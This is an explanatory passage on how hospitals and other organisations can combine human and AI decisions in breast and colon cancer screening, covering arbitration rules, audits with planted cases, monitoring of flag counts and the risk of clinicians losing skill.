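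An AI can also serve as an extra reader alongside the usual two. In the British GEMINI study of 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 examinations that human readers had cleared. Senior readers reviewed these, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 that routine reading had found. That is 122 extra reviews for each additional cancer, though 63 percent of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Used this way, AI reduces misses but adds false alarms and work. Recalls rose by 11.3 percent and readings by 6 percent.

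*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* then combined this check with a simulated change in which the second person didn't read a scan if the first reader and the AI both thought it was clear. With both changes, screening would have found 10.4 percent more cancers with almost the same number of recalls. It would also have required 31 percent fewer readings if one person settled each dispute, but only 19 percent fewer if three people did.

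### Rules for settling disagreements

The rule for settling disagreements can matter as much as the readers' accuracy. The table compares different rules for the hospital's 600 disputed scans, treating a miss as being as bad as 50 false alarms. The totals include the 2 misses and 8 false alarms from scans on which the readers agree.

| Who settles the dispute | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Extra readings |
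|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist | 20 | 200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| The AI | 10 | 390 | 890 | 0 |
| Another radiologist, as accurate as usual | 7 | 20 | 370 | 600 |
| Another radiologist, who finds these scans hard | 15 | 65 | 815 | 600 |

Another radiologist would be well worth adding if their error rates on disputed scans were the usual ones, but readers tend to disagree about difficult scans. In the last row, the other radiologist misses half of the disputed cases of disease and wrongly flags a tenth of the disputed healthy scans. The hospital would then do better to skip the extra readings and flag every disputed scan, at a total cost of 682. It can find out which row applies by recording how disputes turn out.

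Laws and policies often assume that the human's decision should override the AI's. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton argues that this is only one of several reasonable rules, and that the choice should depend on how bad each error is, how fast the decision must be and whether the person may be impaired. If a delivery truck detects that its driver has fallen asleep, it should be able to pull over without the driver's consent. A bank's software can block a suspicious card payment immediately, because a person can easily unblock it. Either the doctor or the AI should be able to order a biopsy of a suspicious mole, because the test is cheap and a missed cancer may be fatal.

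The firm also describes a more elaborate rule for mammograms. The AI sorts the scans into three groups: clearly normal, uncertain and probably cancerous. A radiologist who reads a scan from the last two groups isn't told which group it came from, so they have to judge it independently. A warning appears only if the radiologist clears a scan that the AI put in the probably cancerous group, and then the same radiologist or a colleague looks again. This avoids much of the automation bias that early advice can cause, and it limits second looks to the disagreements most likely to involve a missed cancer.

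None of these rules can be checked when the right answer never becomes known. If a bank rejects a loan application that its AI would have approved, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. It could find out how often such applicants repay by granting a small random sample of the disputed loans and accepting some losses.

### AI decisions with sampled audits

If the AI decides alone, people can check a sample of its decisions afterwards. This arrangement takes the least human attention, but it leaves most of the AI's errors in place because people can correct only the errors in the sample. The checks are mainly useful for showing whether the AI is still working as well as expected, though this is difficult to tell for rare errors.

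Suppose the hospital lets the AI decide everything, and a radiologist rereads 500 of the 9,520 cleared scans, chosen at random. If the AI missed 10 cases, the sample would contain about 0.5 of them on average, and the radiologist would have about a one in three chance of finding any. If the AI missed 20 cases instead, the audit would probably not reveal the change. If the radiologist overlooks the same faint tumours as the AI, the radiologist would find none of the missed cases.

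A targeted audit, which rereads the cleared scans closest to the AI's threshold, finds more misses than a random one. If the closest 62 include 2 of the AI's 10 misses, rereading them finds about 30 times as many misses as rereading 62 cleared scans at random would on average. But a targeted audit can't measure the overall error rate or find misses far from the threshold, so the hospital also needs some random checks.

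Planted cases help to interpret both kinds of audit. Suppose the hospital mixes 50 scans with known disease into the auditor's pile. If the auditor finds 40, their true catch rate is probably between about 70 and 90 percent, so a clean audit is reasonably good news. A clean audit means very little if they find only 15. However, planted cases only measure how well the auditor catches the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

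The hospital can plant cases for the AI too, by running the same set of known scans through it every week. The GEMINI researchers suggest a similar check, in which a clinic could image realistic artificial breasts after any change to its X-ray machines. In their study, the AI flagged 14.6 percent of examinations, up from 13.0 percent in earlier data from the same site, possibly because of an update to the machines' software. The vendor recommended recalibrating the AI, but time and governance constraints prevented it.

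### Monitoring across many cases

Counting how many cases an AI flags can reveal some faults, even when nobody knows the right answers. The hospital's AI normally flags 480 scans in each batch, and chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 40. If the old machine had to produce 4,000 scans instead of 2,000, the AI would flag around 740. Anyone keeping count would notice the increase, even if no single radiologist did.

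But if the AI's misses doubled from 10 to 20 and nothing else changed, the count would fall only from 480 to 470, well within the usual variation. The hospital needs planted cases or patient follow-up to detect such a change. Follow-up is the only direct test, but it is slow. The women in the GEMINI study return every three years, so the researchers couldn't yet say how many cancers both the people and the AI had missed.

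Monitoring should include the cases that never reach the AI. In GEMINI, an old software fault ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, or 29 percent, never went to the AI. The AI also couldn't read about a tenth of the examinations it received, because they fell outside its intended use. People read every examination in that study anyway, but a service that relied on the AI would need somebody to notice that thousands of scans had gone unread.

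### Keeping the skill to take over

Deferral, arbitration and audits all need people who can still do the work without the AI. The best-known evidence that people may lose this ability comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in Poland. The endoscopists' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points after their clinics introduced an AI. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

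But the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so a change in patients or workload could explain some or all of the decline. Bauer (2026) notes in *The Institutional Window* that later correspondence disputed whether AI caused the decline, and that the study now carries a correction.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the studies of skill loss inconsistent, contrasting the Polish result with a prospective trial in which doctors neither gained nor lost skill. It also notes that many of the extra growths AI finds are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI prevents cancers or deaths. A fall in unaided detection may therefore do less harm than the percentages suggest. Skill loss in colonoscopy is plausible and worth measuring, but nobody has shown that it generally happens.

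Bauer argues that a more reliable AI makes the problem worse. In Bauer's model, people learn only when they work through a case in which the AI fails, and they forget when they merely approve its answers. The share of cases they must work through to keep their skill is:

*h* = *γ* ÷ (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is how often the AI fails, *φ* is how fast people learn from failures and *γ* is how fast they forget. With Bauer's figures for radiology, where the AI fails in 10 percent of cases, people must work through 92 percent of all cases. For software, where it fails in 30 percent, they must work through 75 percent. If the radiology AI improved to a 1 percent failure rate, the formula would require people to work through about 99 percent of cases, so the AI would save almost no work.

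These percentages are too high to take literally, because people also learn from cases that the AI gets right and from cases with no AI. But the argument still supports deliberate practice. A radiologist who rarely meets a real AI failure can practise on old ones. The hospital could also use its planted scans for practice by telling the auditor afterwards which ones she missed, so the same audit would test her, train her and check the AI. Random audits alone would be poor practice, since 500 cleared scans contain hardly any disease. Wharton Human AI Research mentions another option, which is to take the AI away from time to time.

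How much practice people need depends on what they may have to take over. A radiologist who reads all the scans from the old machine practises on them every day, and needs skill with the newer machines' scans, which the AI reads, only if the AI fails. Then a screening programme can usually postpone its readings for a few days. A pilot whose autopilot fails can't postpone the landing, so airlines have a much stronger reason to pay for practice in manual flying.
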